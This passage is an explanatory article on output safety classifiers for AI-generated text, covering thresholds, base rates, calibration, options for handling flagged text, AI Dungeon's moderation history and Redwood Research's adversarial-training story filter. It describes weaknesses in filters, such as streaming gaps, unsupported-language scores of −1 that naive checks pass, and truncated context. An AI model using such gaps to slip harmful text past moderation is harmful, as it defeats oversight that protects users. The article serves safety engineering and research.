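# Safety classifiers for AI-generated text: how accurate they are and what to do when text fails

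## How generated text is scored and what happens when it fails

A safety classifier for AI-generated text is a model that scores a language model's writing for harm. Language models are the programs behind ChatGPT and similar assistants, and no developer can inspect in advance everything they might write. Companies that run chatbots, story games and companion apps therefore often place a second model, called an output classifier, between the language model and the user. If a company other than the one behind the application runs the classifier, it is a third-party classifier. OpenAI, Google and Amazon all offer one.

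Many output classifiers are guard models, which are language models trained or instructed to label prompts or responses as safe or unsafe. Artificial Analysis, a firm that tests AI models, explains that a guard model only sorts safe content from unsafe and names the policy that unsafe content breaks, rather than chatting or carrying out tasks.

### From the generator to the user

Suppose someone using a writing application asks for the next scene of a thriller. The application sends this request (the prompt) to its language model (the generator). The generator writes a scene in which a stranger calls the heroine and says, "I know where you live, and tonight I am going to kill you." Before showing the scene to the user, the application sends it to an output classifier, which returns a set of numbers, usually one for each category of harm. The application compares each number with a limit its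 developers chose. If every number is below its limit, the user sees the scene; otherwise, the application has to do something else.

The application decides what to do when text fails. OpenAI's moderation service returns a yes-or-no flag along with a score from 0 to 1 for each category. OpenAI tells developers to treat the scores as signals for their own policy rather than as an automatic block, because even a refusal can be flagged if it mentions the subject it declines to discuss, such as weapons.

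Many applications show text as it is generated, so the user may read the start of a response before the classifier has checked the end. AWS's *Configure streaming response behavior to filter content* describes two modes that developers can choose between on Amazon's cloud service. By default, the system holds back each chunk of text until it has been checked, which adds some delay. In the faster mode, the system sends chunks at once, checks them in the background and blocks whatever follows the first harmful passage it finds. The user may already have read that passage. OpenAI's *Streaming vs Blocking* describes the same risk for OpenAI's own toolkit and recommends the fast setting only for low-risk applications.

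### Prompt, response or whole conversation

An application can check the prompt before the generator starts, the response on its own, or the response together with the conversation that led to it.

Checking the prompt first saves the application from generating text that it would then discard, but a prompt check can only predict harm. In *Separating Prompt Harmfulness from Interaction Safety via Partial Generation*, Mishra, Aggarwal and colleagues (2026) gave about 6,000 prompts to seven freely downloadable models. The prompts' original collectors had labelled 53% of them malicious, but only 8.5% drew a harmful response from at least one model. Part of that gap comes from the labels, because in two of the four source collections "malicious" meant an attempt to override the model's instructions rather than a request for something harmful. When four of the five classifiers that the researchers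 trained were given only the prompt, fewer than half of the exchanges they blocked were harmful. That share rose to around six in ten when they were also given the response.

Prompt checks also miss some harmful responses. In *From Prompt Risk to Response Risk*, Hu, Wei and Atluri (2026) of Microsoft had people rate 1,250 prompts and their responses on the same four-step severity scale. In 40 cases the response was rated worse than the prompt, and in 32 of those the prompt was rated safe. None of the 32 responses reached the top of the scale, but a system that checked responses only after a suspicious prompt would have missed all 32 of them, out of 141 harmful responses in the set.

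Checking the response alone catches harm that is visible in the text, such as explicit instructions, abuse or a graphic description. *SEA-SafeguardBench* (2025), a test of guard models in Southeast Asian languages, considers this usually enough for single questions and answers. But a response such as "Yes, that should work" can't be judged without the question, which could be about a cake or a bomb.

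Many guard models read the conversation but are instructed to judge only part of it. The template in *RAG Makes Guardrails Brittle?* (2025) is typical. It lists the categories of unsafe content, includes the conversation, and instructs the model to assess only the assistant's last message, with "safe" or "unsafe" on the first line and any violated categories on the second. Changing the template's last line makes it check the prompt instead. Context can also cause errors, because a guard model can rate a response as less safe due to the question before it. *SEA-SafeguardBench* compared verdicts on the same responses with and without the prompt and found that including the prompt shifted them systematically, although a safe prompt changed little.

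A classifier can also check a response while it is being written, instead of checking only the prompt or waiting for the full response. Mishra and colleagues found that with the first 30% of a response, their classifiers separated harmful from harmless text about 85 to 95% as well as they did with all of it. I don't expect this to hold for a long story. Their classifiers were detecting compliance with malicious requests, and a model that refuses usually does so in its first few words, whereas a story can become harmful at any point.

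### Scores and thresholds

A guard model that writes "safe" or "unsafe" does not obviously produce a score, but one is available underneath. Before a language model writes a word, it computes a raw number for every word it could write next. Liu, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *On Calibration of LLM-based Guard Models for Reliable Content Moderation*, describe the usual method: take the raw number *u* for "unsafe" and the raw number *s* for "safe", ignore all other words, and compute

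score = e^u / (e^u + e^s).

If *u* is 2 and *s* is 0, the score is 0.88. Other classifiers output scores directly instead of words. In *Iris Content Guard*, Ovalle, Proud and colleagues (2026) removed the part of a language model that writes text and replaced it with two sets of outputs, one for user requests and one for responses. Each set gives 14 scores between 0 and 1, one for each kind of harm. By default, the classifier flags an item if any of the 14 scores reaches 0.5.

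That 0.5 is a threshold, and text that scores at or above it fails. Any threshold produces two kinds of error. A false positive is harmless text that the classifier flags, and a false negative is harmful text that it passes.

If an application generates 1,000,000 outputs and 1% are harmful, there are 10,000 harmful outputs and 990,000 harmless ones. A classifier with 90% recall flags 90% of the harmful outputs, which gives 9,000 correct flags and 1,000 false negatives. If it also flags 2% of the harmless outputs, it produces 19,800 false positives. Of its 28,800 flags, 9,000 are correct, so its precision, the share of flagged text that is harmful, is about 31%. A user who encounters a flag has therefore probably written nothing wrong and received nothing harmful.

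Moving the threshold reduces one kind of error and increases the other. The middle row of the table below is the example just given. The other two rows use invented but plausible figures for the same classifier at a lower and a higher threshold.

| Threshold | Recall | Harmless text flagged | False negatives | False positives | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 97% | 6% | 300 | 59,400 | 14% |
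| 0.5 | 90% | 2% | 1,000 | 19,800 | 31% |
| 0.8 | 70% | 0.3% | 3,000 | 2,970 | 70% |

The right threshold depends on how bad a miss is compared with a false positive. *Safety-Flag* (Hu, 2026), a comparison of moderation models on identical items, gives a formula for the expected loss per item: (1 − π) × F + π × λ × M, where π is the share of text that is harmful, F the share of harmless text flagged, M the share of harmful text missed, and λ the number of false positives considered as bad as one miss. In the table, raising the threshold from 0.5 to 0.8 avoids flagging 16,830 harmless outputs but misses 2,000 more harmful ones, so it is worthwhile only if λ is below about 8. Lowering it from 0.5 to 0.3 catches 700 more harmful outputs but flags 39,600 more harmless ones, so it is worthwhile only if λ is above about 57. A developer might accept that many false positives to catch text that encourages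 suicide but not to catch swearing, which is one reason to set a separate threshold for each category.

In practice, developers often use simpler rules. *Beyond Red-Teaming* (2026) computes two thresholds for each of its classifiers. One maximises the sum of recall and the share of harmless text that passes. The other is the lowest score that any known harmful example received, so that the classifier misses none of them. This guarantee covers only examples already collected, and one harmful example with an unusually low score can lower the threshold so far that much harmless text fails. Ovalle and colleagues instead cap the false positive rate, for example at 5% of safe items, and use the lowest threshold that stays within the cap.

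A threshold is only useful if the scores are spread out enough for it to separate them. General-purpose models that reason before giving a verdict tend to produce scores very close to 0 or 1. One such model, GLM-5.3-Flash, came second to Iris Content Guard on responses when each model used its default verdict. When Ovalle and colleagues held every model to the 5% budget, GLM-5.3-Flash caught 48.3% of harmful responses and Iris Content Guard caught 93.2%.

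### Why rare harm makes most flags wrong

Precision depends heavily on the base rate, which is the share of all scored text that is harmful. If only 0.1% of the million outputs were harmful, the same classifier would make 900 correct flags and 19,980 false ones, and its precision would fall to about 4%. On a test set in which half the items are harmful, a common design, its precision would be 98%.

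Psychologists call neglecting this effect the base-rate fallacy. Stefan Axelsson applied it to computer security in 2000, arguing that an intrusion detection system is useful only if its false alarm rate is very low. *Base-Rate Fallacy Redux and a Deep Dive Review in Cybersecurity* (2022) finds that researchers in that field still have no clear idea of how low it must be. *PreAct-Bench* (2026), a test of models that monitor other models, accounts for the effect by computing precision at an assumed base rate of 8%. It counts a monitor as informative if it catches at least 75% of bad cases and at least 70% of its flags are right. At a base rate of 8%, a monitor that just meets both conditions flags about 2.8% of harmless cases. At a base rate of 1%, only about a fifth of the same monitor's flags would be right.

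The base rate in a real application is usually the hardest number to get. In the corpus that Mishra and colleagues built, 3.66% of responses were harmful, and about half of the prompts were labeled malicious. The rate of harmful responses is probably much lower in an ordinary writing or homework application. A developer who has only a vendor's test results should recompute precision using at least a rough estimate of the base rate in the application's own traffic.

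### Reading a score as a probability

A classifier is well calibrated if its scores match how often text is in fact harmful, so that about 80% of the texts it scores at 0.8 are harmful. To measure calibration, researchers group the classifier's verdicts into bins by confidence and find the gap in each bin between average confidence and the share of correct verdicts. The average of these gaps, weighted by the number of verdicts in each bin, is the expected calibration error. Liu and colleagues measured it for nine guard models in 2024 and found that most were overconfident. Many of their verdicts had confidence above 90% that the models' accuracy did not justify. The study left out commercial scoring services because their scores do not translate simply into probabilities.

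Temperature scaling reduces overconfidence and takes little computation. It divides the logarithm of the odds by a constant fitted on labelled examples. For the general-purpose model Llama-3.1-8B, Hu fitted a constant of 9, which turns a score of 0.99 into about 0.62. Across the six general-purpose models Hu compared, the correction cut calibration error by a factor of 2.8 to 6. It changed no verdicts, because it preserves the order of the scores and leaves a score of 0.5 unchanged, so a classifier that mistakes thrillers for threats will still do so, but with less confidence.

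The probability that a score represents also depends on how common harmful text is. If a score of 0.8 means an 80% chance of harm on a test set that is half harmful, it means about a 4% chance where only 1% of text is harmful, assuming that the harmful texts are similar in both settings and so are the harmless ones. Scores also change when the vendor changes the model. OpenAI warns developers that it plans to keep upgrading its classifier and that policies based on particular scores may need recalibration.

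### Identical words, different labels

Whether a sentence is harmful can depend on how it is used. "I know where you live, and tonight I am going to kill you" is an ordinary line in a thriller. If a man has an assistant write the same sentence and sends it to his ex-wife, it is a threat to a real person, and an application should not help him. If a news report on his trial quotes the sentence, it is evidence that the public has reason to read.

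A classifier that receives only the sentence gives all three copies the same score, so any threshold either passes the threat or blocks the harmless lines from the novelist and the reporter. A larger model or more training data will not help, because the input lacks the information that separates the cases. If 97 of 100 copies come from stories and news and 3 are real threats, the best possible score for the sentence is 0.03, which is perfectly calibrated but does not identify which copies are threats.

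The missing information is often that the text belongs to a story or roleplay. A fictional frame does not excuse everything, because readers can still use working weapon instructions that a character reads aloud.

Studies of online comments show that context changes people's judgments, though not always in the same direction. *Toxicity Detection* (2020) gave 250 comments to two separate groups of annotators, one of which also saw the context. Context changed the label of about 5% of the comments: 9 went from acceptable to toxic and 4 from toxic to acceptable. In *Revisiting Contextual Toxicity Detection in Conversations* (2021), context mainly corrected labels from toxic to non-toxic. The 5% figure is small, but it comes from online discussions. In an application where most of the text is fiction, context should affect the labels of far more of the violent sentences.

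Language models that grade text have the same difficulty even when given the whole response. Hu and colleagues at Microsoft examined 329 errors in grading responses and attributed 47% to educational or explanatory framing and 43% to words that triggered a label regardless of how they were used.

The result also depends on how the written policy defines unsafe content. *Evaluating Criterion-Conditioned Behaviour of Large Language Models in Content Moderation* (2026) has models judge content by different criteria. Under one, content is unsafe if sensitive expressions are explicit, repeated, severe or dominant in it. Under another, it is unsafe only if it gives details that someone could act on, so a mere request for a harmful procedure is safe. In all three settings, the caller's sentence could be unsafe under the first criterion but would be safe under the second. Commercial categories can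 be as broad as the first criterion. OpenAI's *Omni-moderation-2024-09-26 Information for developers* (2026) defines violence as "Content that depicts death, violence, or physical injury", with no exception for novels or news. A high violence score for a murder scene is therefore correct under that definition, but the application still has to determine whether the scene is a problem.

### What an application can do with text that fails

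Once text has reached the threshold, the application has six main options:

- It can regenerate, drawing new text from the generator until one version passes, a method also called rejection sampling, whose cost grows with the share of drafts that fail.
- It can show a warning, a message telling the user that it has withheld text or that the text may be harmful.
- It can refuse, usually with a fixed sentence in place of the response.
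- It can cut or edit the text so that the offending part disappears and the rest remains.
- It can use a fallback, passing the flagged request to a different model, usually a less capable one.
- It can send the text to a person for review, before or after the user sees it.

Software for developers offers several responses to failed text as settings. Guardrails AI's *OnFail Actions* shows what each of its settings does with one failing output, "damn you!". The software can ask the language model again with an error message that lists the forbidden words, cut the text to "you!", return nothing, or let the text through and record the failure. The cut text passes the check but no longer makes sense, which shows the weakness of editing.

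Developers can sensibly begin by having the filter record what it detects without acting on it. AWS's *Options for handling harmful content detected by Amazon Bedrock Guardrails* calls this detect mode and recommends it for finding false positives before the filter changes or blocks any customer's text. Google notes that a filter can leave the user with no response, so developers have to decide what to show instead, and that most chatbots show a canned apology.

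The right option depends on the classifier's precision as much as on the type of harm. With the classifier from the example, more than two thirds of flags fall on harmless text. If the system responds to a flag by quietly generating a second draft, a false positive delays the user only briefly, but if it refuses in the middle of a story, the user loses the scene. If people review every flag, at one minute each, 28,800 flags take 480 hours, including 330 spent on harmless text. Teams can save time by sending people only the items the classifier is least sure about, provided that it tends to be less sure when it is wrong. When Hu simulated handing over the least confident half of all items, the error rate on the rest fell from 17.3% to 8.4% for Gemma-2-9B. For OLMo-2-7B, which misses more than half of harmful text, it was still 24.7%.

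## AI Dungeon: from a keyword filter to scores with limits set by players

The Utah company Latitude has tried most of these responses in its text adventure game, AI Dungeon, since the game launched in December 2019. A player types what a character does, such as "I draw my sword", and a language model writes what happens next. The stories have no fixed plot or ending, so violence, sex and anything else found in fiction can come up on any turn.

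Latitude built the first version of AI Dungeon on a model that OpenAI had released for anyone to use. In July 2020 it added GPT-3, OpenAI's much stronger commercial model. OpenAI made most GPT-3 customers use its filters for profanity, hate speech and sexual content but exempted Latitude, according to Wired's *It Began as an AI-Fueled Dungeon Game. It Got Much Darker* (2021).

Latitude had some word filters of its own. An optional "safe mode" dropped suggestions that contained certain words. Some players found that this improved the erotic writing because the remaining suggestions used more analogies and euphemisms. In 2020, players also noticed that the game was replacing the word "rape" with "respect". The rest of the scene stayed the same, and Latitude later dropped the replacement.

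### The filter of April 2021

Players had noticed from the game's early months that it sometimes wrote children into sexual scenes. OpenAI and Latitude give different accounts of who raised the problem in 2021. OpenAI told Wired that a new monitoring system had revealed in April that players were typing words that led the game to generate sexual stories about children, and that it asked Latitude to act immediately. Latitude writes in *OpenAI and Filters*, a help page with a 2023 copyright notice, that it had noticed such stories among those that players published, and that it was the one to approach OpenAI.

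By Latitude's account, OpenAI then changed its content policy to prohibit such stories, a change Latitude supported, and offered it two ways to comply. Latitude could build its own filter in a very short time, or it could adopt OpenAI's filters, which did not allow sex or fantasy violence and so would have ruled out much of what happens in an adventure game. Latitude believed OpenAI might shut it down if it did not comply, so it built its own filter in a hurry.

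The filter went live on April 26 as an unannounced test, according to the magazine Utah Business. Players whose stories triggered it saw only the message "The AI doesn't know what to say." Latitude said in a blog post the next day that the filter was meant to stop sexual or suggestive content involving minors, including fantasy characters who appear to be minors. It promised to keep supporting consensual adult content, violence and profanity.

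Players soon found that the filter also stopped harmless text. In the best-known example, a player could not mention an "8-year-old laptop" without a warning. Vice's *Text Adventure Game Community In Chaos Over Moderators Reading Their Erotica* reported two more examples from one player. In one story, about a ballerina who twisted an ankle, the filter reacted just after the player used the word "fuck". In the other, the player's character was a mother, and the filter blocked her from hugging her children goodbye before work. Latitude's chief executive, Nick Walton, confirmed that these flags were errors. Players also posted screenshots of text that the filter had wrongly let through.

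### Bans, human readers and text the player did not write

A wrong flag could get a player banned, because the first version of the filter issued bans automatically. Latitude later admitted that some of those bans were mistakes.

A flag could also lead a Latitude employee to read a private story. Latitude told players that its reviewers would stop reading if a flag looked wrong but might read the player's other stories if it looked right. Many of those stories were intimate. A player who had found a security flaw in the game, since fixed, downloaded several hundred thousand adventures and analysed 188,000 of them. About 31% contained words suggesting they were sexually explicit. Some players told Vice that they used such stories as therapy. One of them, a survivor of child sexual abuse, compared the review to discovering a hidden camera in the bedroom.

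Reviewers at other companies read the stories too. In May 2021, about 100 excerpts from AI Dungeon appeared on the message board 4chan. Latitude's *Taskup Data Incident* traces them to a contractor who was labelling text for OpenAI to help it detect sexual content about children. Latitude had not known that OpenAI was sharing players' stories for this purpose. Classifiers learn from examples that people have labelled, so using users' private text to build a better filter creates a privacy risk.

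Latitude also punished some players for sentences that its own software had written. A language model continues the story so far, so what it writes on one turn becomes part of its input on the next. A filter that checks the input cannot distinguish the player's words from the model's by the text alone. Some players reported that the game produced sexual content unprompted, according to Techdirt's *Content Moderation Case Study* (2021).

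The training data was part of the cause. Players found unsafe material in the text that Latitude had used for fine-tuning, which is further training to adapt a model to a particular use. Latitude removed the material and trained a new model, but then learned that the data used to train OpenAI's original model also contained unsafe material. As a result, the game kept producing text that could get its players banned.

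Players reacted strongly against the filter. About three weeks after its launch, the game's rating in Google's app store had fallen to 2.6 out of 5, from a high of 4.8. Utah Business reported that the online chat community of NovelAI, a new competitor, grew from nothing to more than 6,000 members in a few days, before NovelAI offered even an early test version.

### Why matching words fails

Latitude described the filter at the time as an "automated system" and a "model", and later as "a simple filter solution". Techdirt calls it a blocklist (a list of forbidden words and phrases) and reports that players objected to keyword searches of their private stories. The reported errors are the ones that word matching produces, though the software may also have used other methods.

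A blocklist compares text with stored words or patterns. To find sexual content about children, it has to look for words that suggest a child, words that suggest sex, or both together. "8-year-old" matches the usual pattern for a child's age even when the next word is "laptop", because the pattern ignores the noun that follows. A developer can add an exception for laptops, but then needs others for whisky, grudges, cars and other things described by their age. The word "fuck" in the ballerina's story causes a similar problem, because it can describe sex or express pain.

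Requiring both a sexual word and a child-related word in the same story would not have solved this in AI Dungeon, because sexual words were so common there. If 31% of 188,000 stories contain sexual words, that is about 58,300. Suppose one in ten of those also mentions a child for an unrelated reason, such as describing a character's family. The rule would then flag about 5,800 harmless stories. If one story in a thousand broke the policy and the rule caught all 188, only about 3% of its flags would be correct. The one in ten and the one in a thousand are invented, but precision stays low unless banned stories are far more common or coincidental matches are far rarer.

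A blocklist also has no threshold to adjust. A word either matches or does not, so a developer can accept a few more misses in return for fewer false positives only by deleting entries from the list. Deleting "8-year-old" would allow a mention of an 8-year-old laptop, but it would also let through text the filter is meant to block.

Latitude therefore paired a crude detector with automatic bans, the response that does the most damage when a flag is wrong.

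### August 2021: sending flagged requests to another model

By May 2021, OpenAI was requiring Latitude to use OpenAI's filtering technology, a spokesperson told Wired. This brought back the problem Latitude had tried to avoid in April, because OpenAI's filter covered more than Latitude's policy did. In mid-August, Latitude announced an agreement under which the game would no longer block players whose input triggered OpenAI's filter. Instead, it would send the request to one of Latitude's own models, which would continue the story.

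This is a fallback, and Anthropic uses the same idea in 2026 when it passes flagged requests from Claude Fable to a less capable model. Latitude acknowledged that its own models would respond more slowly, as Techdirt reports. But AI Dungeon's players could expect fewer wrong flags and suspensions and more freedom in their stories. When OpenAI's filter flagged a harmless request, the player now had to wait longer for a response instead of losing the scene or the account.

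The arrangement worked because the two companies had different rules. A gory battle or a sex scene between adults could trigger OpenAI's filter without breaking Latitude's policy, so Latitude could reasonably handle such requests on its own model. Sexual content about children broke both companies' rules, and moving a request to another model didn't make it acceptable, so Latitude still needed its own filter for that content.

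Latitude stopped having people review private stories in the same month.

### The Walls Approach

By the end of 2022, Latitude had published a new policy called the Walls Approach, under which it restricts what the AI can generate but does not punish players when the AI reaches a limit. Unpublished single-player stories bring no flags, suspensions or bans, and no human reviews the cases in which the AI hits a boundary, according to Latitude's *How does content moderation work?*, a page with a 2024 copyright notice. Latitude also encrypts stored stories but must decrypt parts of them for the model to continue the text.

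Published stories are treated differently because other people can read them. The community guidelines apply, and an AI tool suggests an age rating before publication. An author who thinks the rating is wrong can ask for a human review.

There is a strong case for dropping penalties when a model writes most of the text. A harmful passage in AI Dungeon may mean only that the model took the story somewhere the player did not intend, whereas a harmful post on a social network is good evidence about the person who wrote it.

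But under this policy, a player who keeps trying to get prohibited text faces no consequence, and Latitude has given up its main way of noticing what the filter misses. Prevention therefore depends almost entirely on the filter's recall, which Latitude has not published. Its statement that players now "rarely have issues with our filters" is about false positives, which players notice and complain about; they may not report prohibited text that the filter misses.

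### How the game replaces a response that fails

In 2023 Latitude released a rebuilt version of the game, called Phoenix, and replaced the old safe mode, which had still let through scenes that made some players uncomfortable. It hired Hive, a company that sells moderation software, to score the AI's writing with a third-party classifier. The process, as described in Latitude's *Managing content safety in AI Dungeon* and in the page on content moderation, runs as follows:

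1. The player chooses one of three settings. Safe is the default, and Latitude compares it to a PG film. Moderate is closer to PG-13, and Mature to R.
2. The player types an action, and the language model writes several possible responses.
3. Latitude sends the model's output to Hive, which returns a safety score.
4. The game compares the score with the limit that the player's setting implies. If one response fails, the game can show another that passes, and the player never sees the failed one.
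5. If no response passes, the game shows a message that explains what happened and suggests ways to continue.

Latitude says Hive deletes each text after scoring it and does not use it for training. Players had good reason to want that promise after the 2021 leak.

Letting players set the limit makes sense for violence or for sex between adults. The threshold formula in the previous section depends on how many false positives are as bad as one miss, which varies from player to player for this kind of content. Someone who wants a gentle story will give up a few harmless sentences to avoid one gory one, while a horror fan will not. Each player is affected by both kinds of error, and so is well placed to choose. The objection to sexual content about children does not depend on what the player is comfortable reading, and Latitude keeps that limit fixed at every setting.

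Bugs have affected the safety settings that players choose. Latitude's *Product Updates* (2023) lists a fix for a settings screen that did not always display the player's current safety level. Another fix concerned players who ended up with Mature and ChatGPT selected together, a combination that the game was supposed to prevent. The choice of model could therefore restrict which safety settings were available. The only age check that Latitude describes for the Mature setting is a confirmation that the player is at least 18.

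Preparing several responses in advance saves time but uses more computing power. If 10% of responses fail, a game that generates three every turn can replace a failed one immediately. Generating a second response only when the first fails reduces the average to about 1.1 per turn, but the player waits longer on one turn in ten.

Responses on the same turn tend to fail together because they continue the same story. If each response had an independent 10% chance of failing, three would all fail once in 1,000 turns. In a scene so violent that 80% of responses fail, all three fail about half the time. Messages will therefore be rare overall but frequent in certain scenes. Latitude writes that it generates "several" responses and that messages appear in "rare instances", but gives no number for either.

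Replacement does not correct the classifier's misses either. The classifier in the earlier example has 90% recall and a 2% false positive rate. If 1% of the model's responses are unacceptable, about 0.1% of those that pass are unacceptable. In a scene where half of the responses are unacceptable, about 9% of those that pass are. Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, has measured how well this kind of regeneration works on stories.

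Replacing text silently also hides false positives. A player who never sees the blocked sentence will not complain about it, and Latitude does not read private stories to look for such cases. Latitude heard the complaint about the laptop because the 2021 filter interrupted the player. A developer who replaces text silently needs to record at least how often text fails in each category, or the filter could become much too strict without anyone noticing.

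### What a Hive score means

For each category of content, Hive's text classifier returns a whole number from 0 (clean or unrelated to the category) to 3 (most severe), not a probability. The main categories in Hive's *Using Text Moderation API* are sexual content, hate, violence, bullying and spam. Some categories, including spam and child exploitation, are scored only 0 or 3. In those categories, a 3 means that the content is present, not how severe it is.

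A 2 for sexual content therefore means that the classifier has matched the text to Hive's description of level 2, which covers nudity and suggestive language without explicit detail. The number does not show how sure the classifier is, so a developer cannot use it to set a stricter limit for doubtful cases, as they could with a score between 0 and 1.

Like OpenAI, Hive leaves the application's developer to set a threshold for each category and decide what happens to text that fails. Each category has only three useful thresholds. Hive gives the example of a dating service that allows level 2 for sexual content but blocks level 2 in every other category.

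Hive's sample code flags any text that scores 3 and then prints "We should ban this guy!" That may suit a chat room, where a person wrote the message. A game that did the same with text from its own AI would repeat Latitude's 2021 mistake of banning players for what the AI wrote.

The definitions are much more precise than a list of words. The detailed class list in Hive's *Text Moderation* gives both parental affection and "fuck" used as plain profanity a score of 0 for sexual content. The child exploitation category requires a sexual element and enough context to infer that someone is under 18, and explicitly includes roleplay. Under these definitions, the laptop, the injured ballerina and the mother hugging her children should all pass. However, the definitions only describe what Hive wants the classifier to do, not how often it succeeds.

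Hive supports about 30 languages, but not every category in each of them. The language table on the overview page of Hive's *Text Moderation* lists the child exploitation category for English alone. Hive returns a score of −1 for any category it does not support in the language of the text. An application that only checks whether a score has reached the threshold will pass that text, because −1 is lower than any threshold. A developer has to treat −1 as "not checked" and decide separately how to handle the text.

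By default, a request to Hive can contain at most 1,024 characters, or roughly 170 English words. That is enough for a short game response but not for the story before it. Latitude describes sending Hive the model's output and does not mention sending earlier text. If Hive receives only the output, the text it scores may not include a character's age or the fact that a fight is only a rehearsal.

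Longer text has to be classified in pieces. Ably's chat service, which uses Hive, splits a long message into overlapping parts and rejects the whole message if any part fails, according to its documentation, *Hive (Model Only)*. This rule increases false positives. If the classifier wrongly flags 2% of harmless parts and its errors are independent, it will wrongly reject nearly 10% of harmless messages that are five parts long.

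### One swordfight at three settings

Suppose a player is fighting a pirate captain and types "I attack." The model writes three responses:

- **Surrender:** "You knock the captain's sword into the sea, and he raises his hands."
- **Wound:** "Your blade cuts the captain's arm. He staggers back, bleeding, and swings again."
- **Death:** "You drive your sword through the captain's chest. Blood spreads across the deck as he dies."

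According to Latitude's *What are the AI Safety Settings?*, Safe prevents violent content, Moderate limits some of it and Mature does not limit it. Taken literally, Safe would exclude the whole fight, but Latitude also compares Safe to PG, and its rules for published stories suggest what it considers suitable at that level. In Latitude's *Community Guidelines*, a pirate swordfight in which the aim is to capture the enemy captain and nobody suffers a major injury gets the rating comparable to PG. Injury without gore is comparable to PG-13, and serious blood and death to R. These story ratings are separate from the play setting, but both use the same film ratings as a guide.

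The table applies those ratings to the three responses. It also gives the scores that Hive's written definitions imply, which may differ from what the classifier would return.

| Response | Passes at | Violence | Weapons | Violent description |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Surrender | Safe, Moderate, Mature | 1 | 1 or 2 | 0 |
| Wound | Moderate, Mature | 1 | 1 or 2 | 3 |
| Death | Mature | 1 | 1 or 2 | 3 |

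If the game checks the death first, then the wound and then the surrender, a player on Mature reads about the captain's death, one on Moderate about his wound and one on Safe about his surrender. None of them learns that the other versions existed. If the player had typed "I stab the captain through the heart", all three responses would probably have described his death, and the player on Safe would have seen a message.

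It is hard to get these results from Hive's scores. Hive designed its violence category largely around threats, with serious threats at level 3, encouragement of violence at level 2 and neutral descriptions, such as recounting a story, at level 1. All three responses are descriptions, so any violence threshold would pass or block all three. The "violent description" category, which Hive still labels as beta, separates the surrender from the other two but scores a wound and a death the same. Latitude does not publish which Hive scores each setting allows, so it is unclear how the game distinguishes PG-13 violence from R.

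Dialogue can even make the surrender, in which nobody gets hurt, score higher for violence than the scene in which the captain dies. Suppose the surrender began with the player's character shouting, "Drop your sword or I'll cut your throat." Hive reserves violence level 3 for threats that seem serious, deliberate and realistic, and without the rest of the story this one might qualify. Hive lowers the score when the context clearly marks violent language as a joke or an exaggeration, but characters in an adventure story usually mean their threats, which are harmless only because the story is fiction.

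Hive's documentation contains no accuracy figure for its text classifier, on fiction or anything else, so the rate of such mistakes is unknown. Hive has advertised 89% precision at 90% recall for detecting knives, but those figures appear to describe its image classifier. The text classifier's training data includes social media, chat and livestreaming, where a threat is more likely to be real than in a novel, so results from those settings might not carry over to stories.

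A game developer would have to measure a classifier's accuracy on the game's own text. Estimating a false positive rate of about 2% to within one percentage point would take roughly 750 passages that people have labeled harmless. Estimating recall would take a separate set of harmful passages.

### What the fixed limit covers

One filter stays on even at the Mature setting. Latitude calls it the SCIM filter, short for "Sexual Content Involving Minors", and warns that it is "not always 100% accurate". When it stops a story, a window appears with a button for players who believe the filter made a mistake. Pressing the button lets the player continue and sends the story anonymously to Latitude, which reviews it to improve the filter. Latitude does not explain whether the button also releases the blocked text.

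The button gives Latitude information about false positives that silent replacement would not. It also creates an exception to the promise that humans never review such cases. Latitude's *Does the team behind AI Dungeon read my unpublished content?*, which has a 2026 copyright notice, states more carefully that staff read a player's input only with permission or when the player submits feedback that includes it.

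A third kind of interruption, which players can mistake for the filter, is a line in the story such as "I'm sorry, but I can't continue". The language model produces these refusals because of its training, and Latitude advises players to try again.

Latitude's help pages differ on what the fixed filter covers. They carry copyright years instead of publication dates, so their exact order is uncertain. *What is Private, Unlisted, and Published Content?*, marked 2024, says the filter "stops extremist content" in private stories too. The content moderation page, also marked 2024, specifies content that promotes or glorifies the sexual exploitation of children. *What triggers the AI filter?*, marked 2026, calls such content the "only intended trigger".

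The narrower description is more likely to be correct, because it appears on the more recent page and matches the filter's name. "Extremist" may have been a loose word for extreme content. If a player is writing a thriller about a terrorist cell, the game might refuse to continue the plot under the broader description but should continue it under the narrower one.

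## Redwood Research's story filter: generating again until the text passes

AI Dungeon replaces a failed response with one that passes, but Latitude has published no figures on how much harmful text still gets through or how the replacements affect the stories. Redwood Research measured both, using fan fiction. *Adversarial training for high-stakes reliability* (Ziegler, Nix and colleagues, 2022) describes a system that reads three sentences of a story and writes a fourth. A classifier estimates the chance that the new sentence adds an injury. If the estimate is too high, the system discards the sentence and generates another, up to 100 times.

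Redwood built its filter as a research experiment, to find out whether training could make an AI system almost never make one kind of mistake. It used injuries in stories as a stand-in for the catastrophes that much more powerful systems might cause. Its models were small, with 2.7 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers that a model learns) in the generator and 304 million in the classifier. But Redwood also paid people to check about 100,000 sentences and to judge the quality of the writing, so the experiment is an unusually full record of how regeneration affects fiction.

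### What counted as an injury

A sentence failed if it introduced a new injury to a living person or animal, or revealed that an earlier injury was worse than a reader would have thought. The injury had to be at least as bad as a bruise or a cut, and it had to begin before the sentence ended. Illness and death also counted. This definition is much narrower than the violence categories of commercial classifiers. The threat to kill the heroine in the thriller would pass, because the caller has not hurt anyone yet. Some fan fiction was still hard to label. After Redwood ruled that damage to skeletons and robots did not count, labellers had to ask whether injuries to vampires and the Terminator did.

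Every text in the experiment was fiction, so the classifier's task did not include judging whether a fictional frame made something acceptable. It did have to use the story's context. One early version passed the sentence "It had the effect that you'd expect" after the narrator had aimed a gun at a man and pulled the trigger. That sentence mentions no injury, and the injury is clear only from the sentence before it.

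More than 100 people labelled sentences for Redwood, though 25 of them supplied over 95% of the labels. They answered yes, no or unsure, and Redwood counted "unsure" as an injury in training to make the classifier more cautious. Because injuries are rare in most stories, the researchers searched for training examples with rules much like a blocklist's, such as finding "sliced" near a mention of a weapon but not near food. Crude rules did little harm because people labelled the sentences afterwards.

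For the final test, two people labelled each of 100,033 sentences that the generator had written for randomly chosen story excerpts, and a third settled disagreements. They found an injury in 2,447 of the sentences (2.4%). Most sentences plainly contained no injury, so they were easy to agree on. The first two labellers disagreed on 391 sentences, about one for every six that contained an injury.

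### Setting the threshold by its effect on the story

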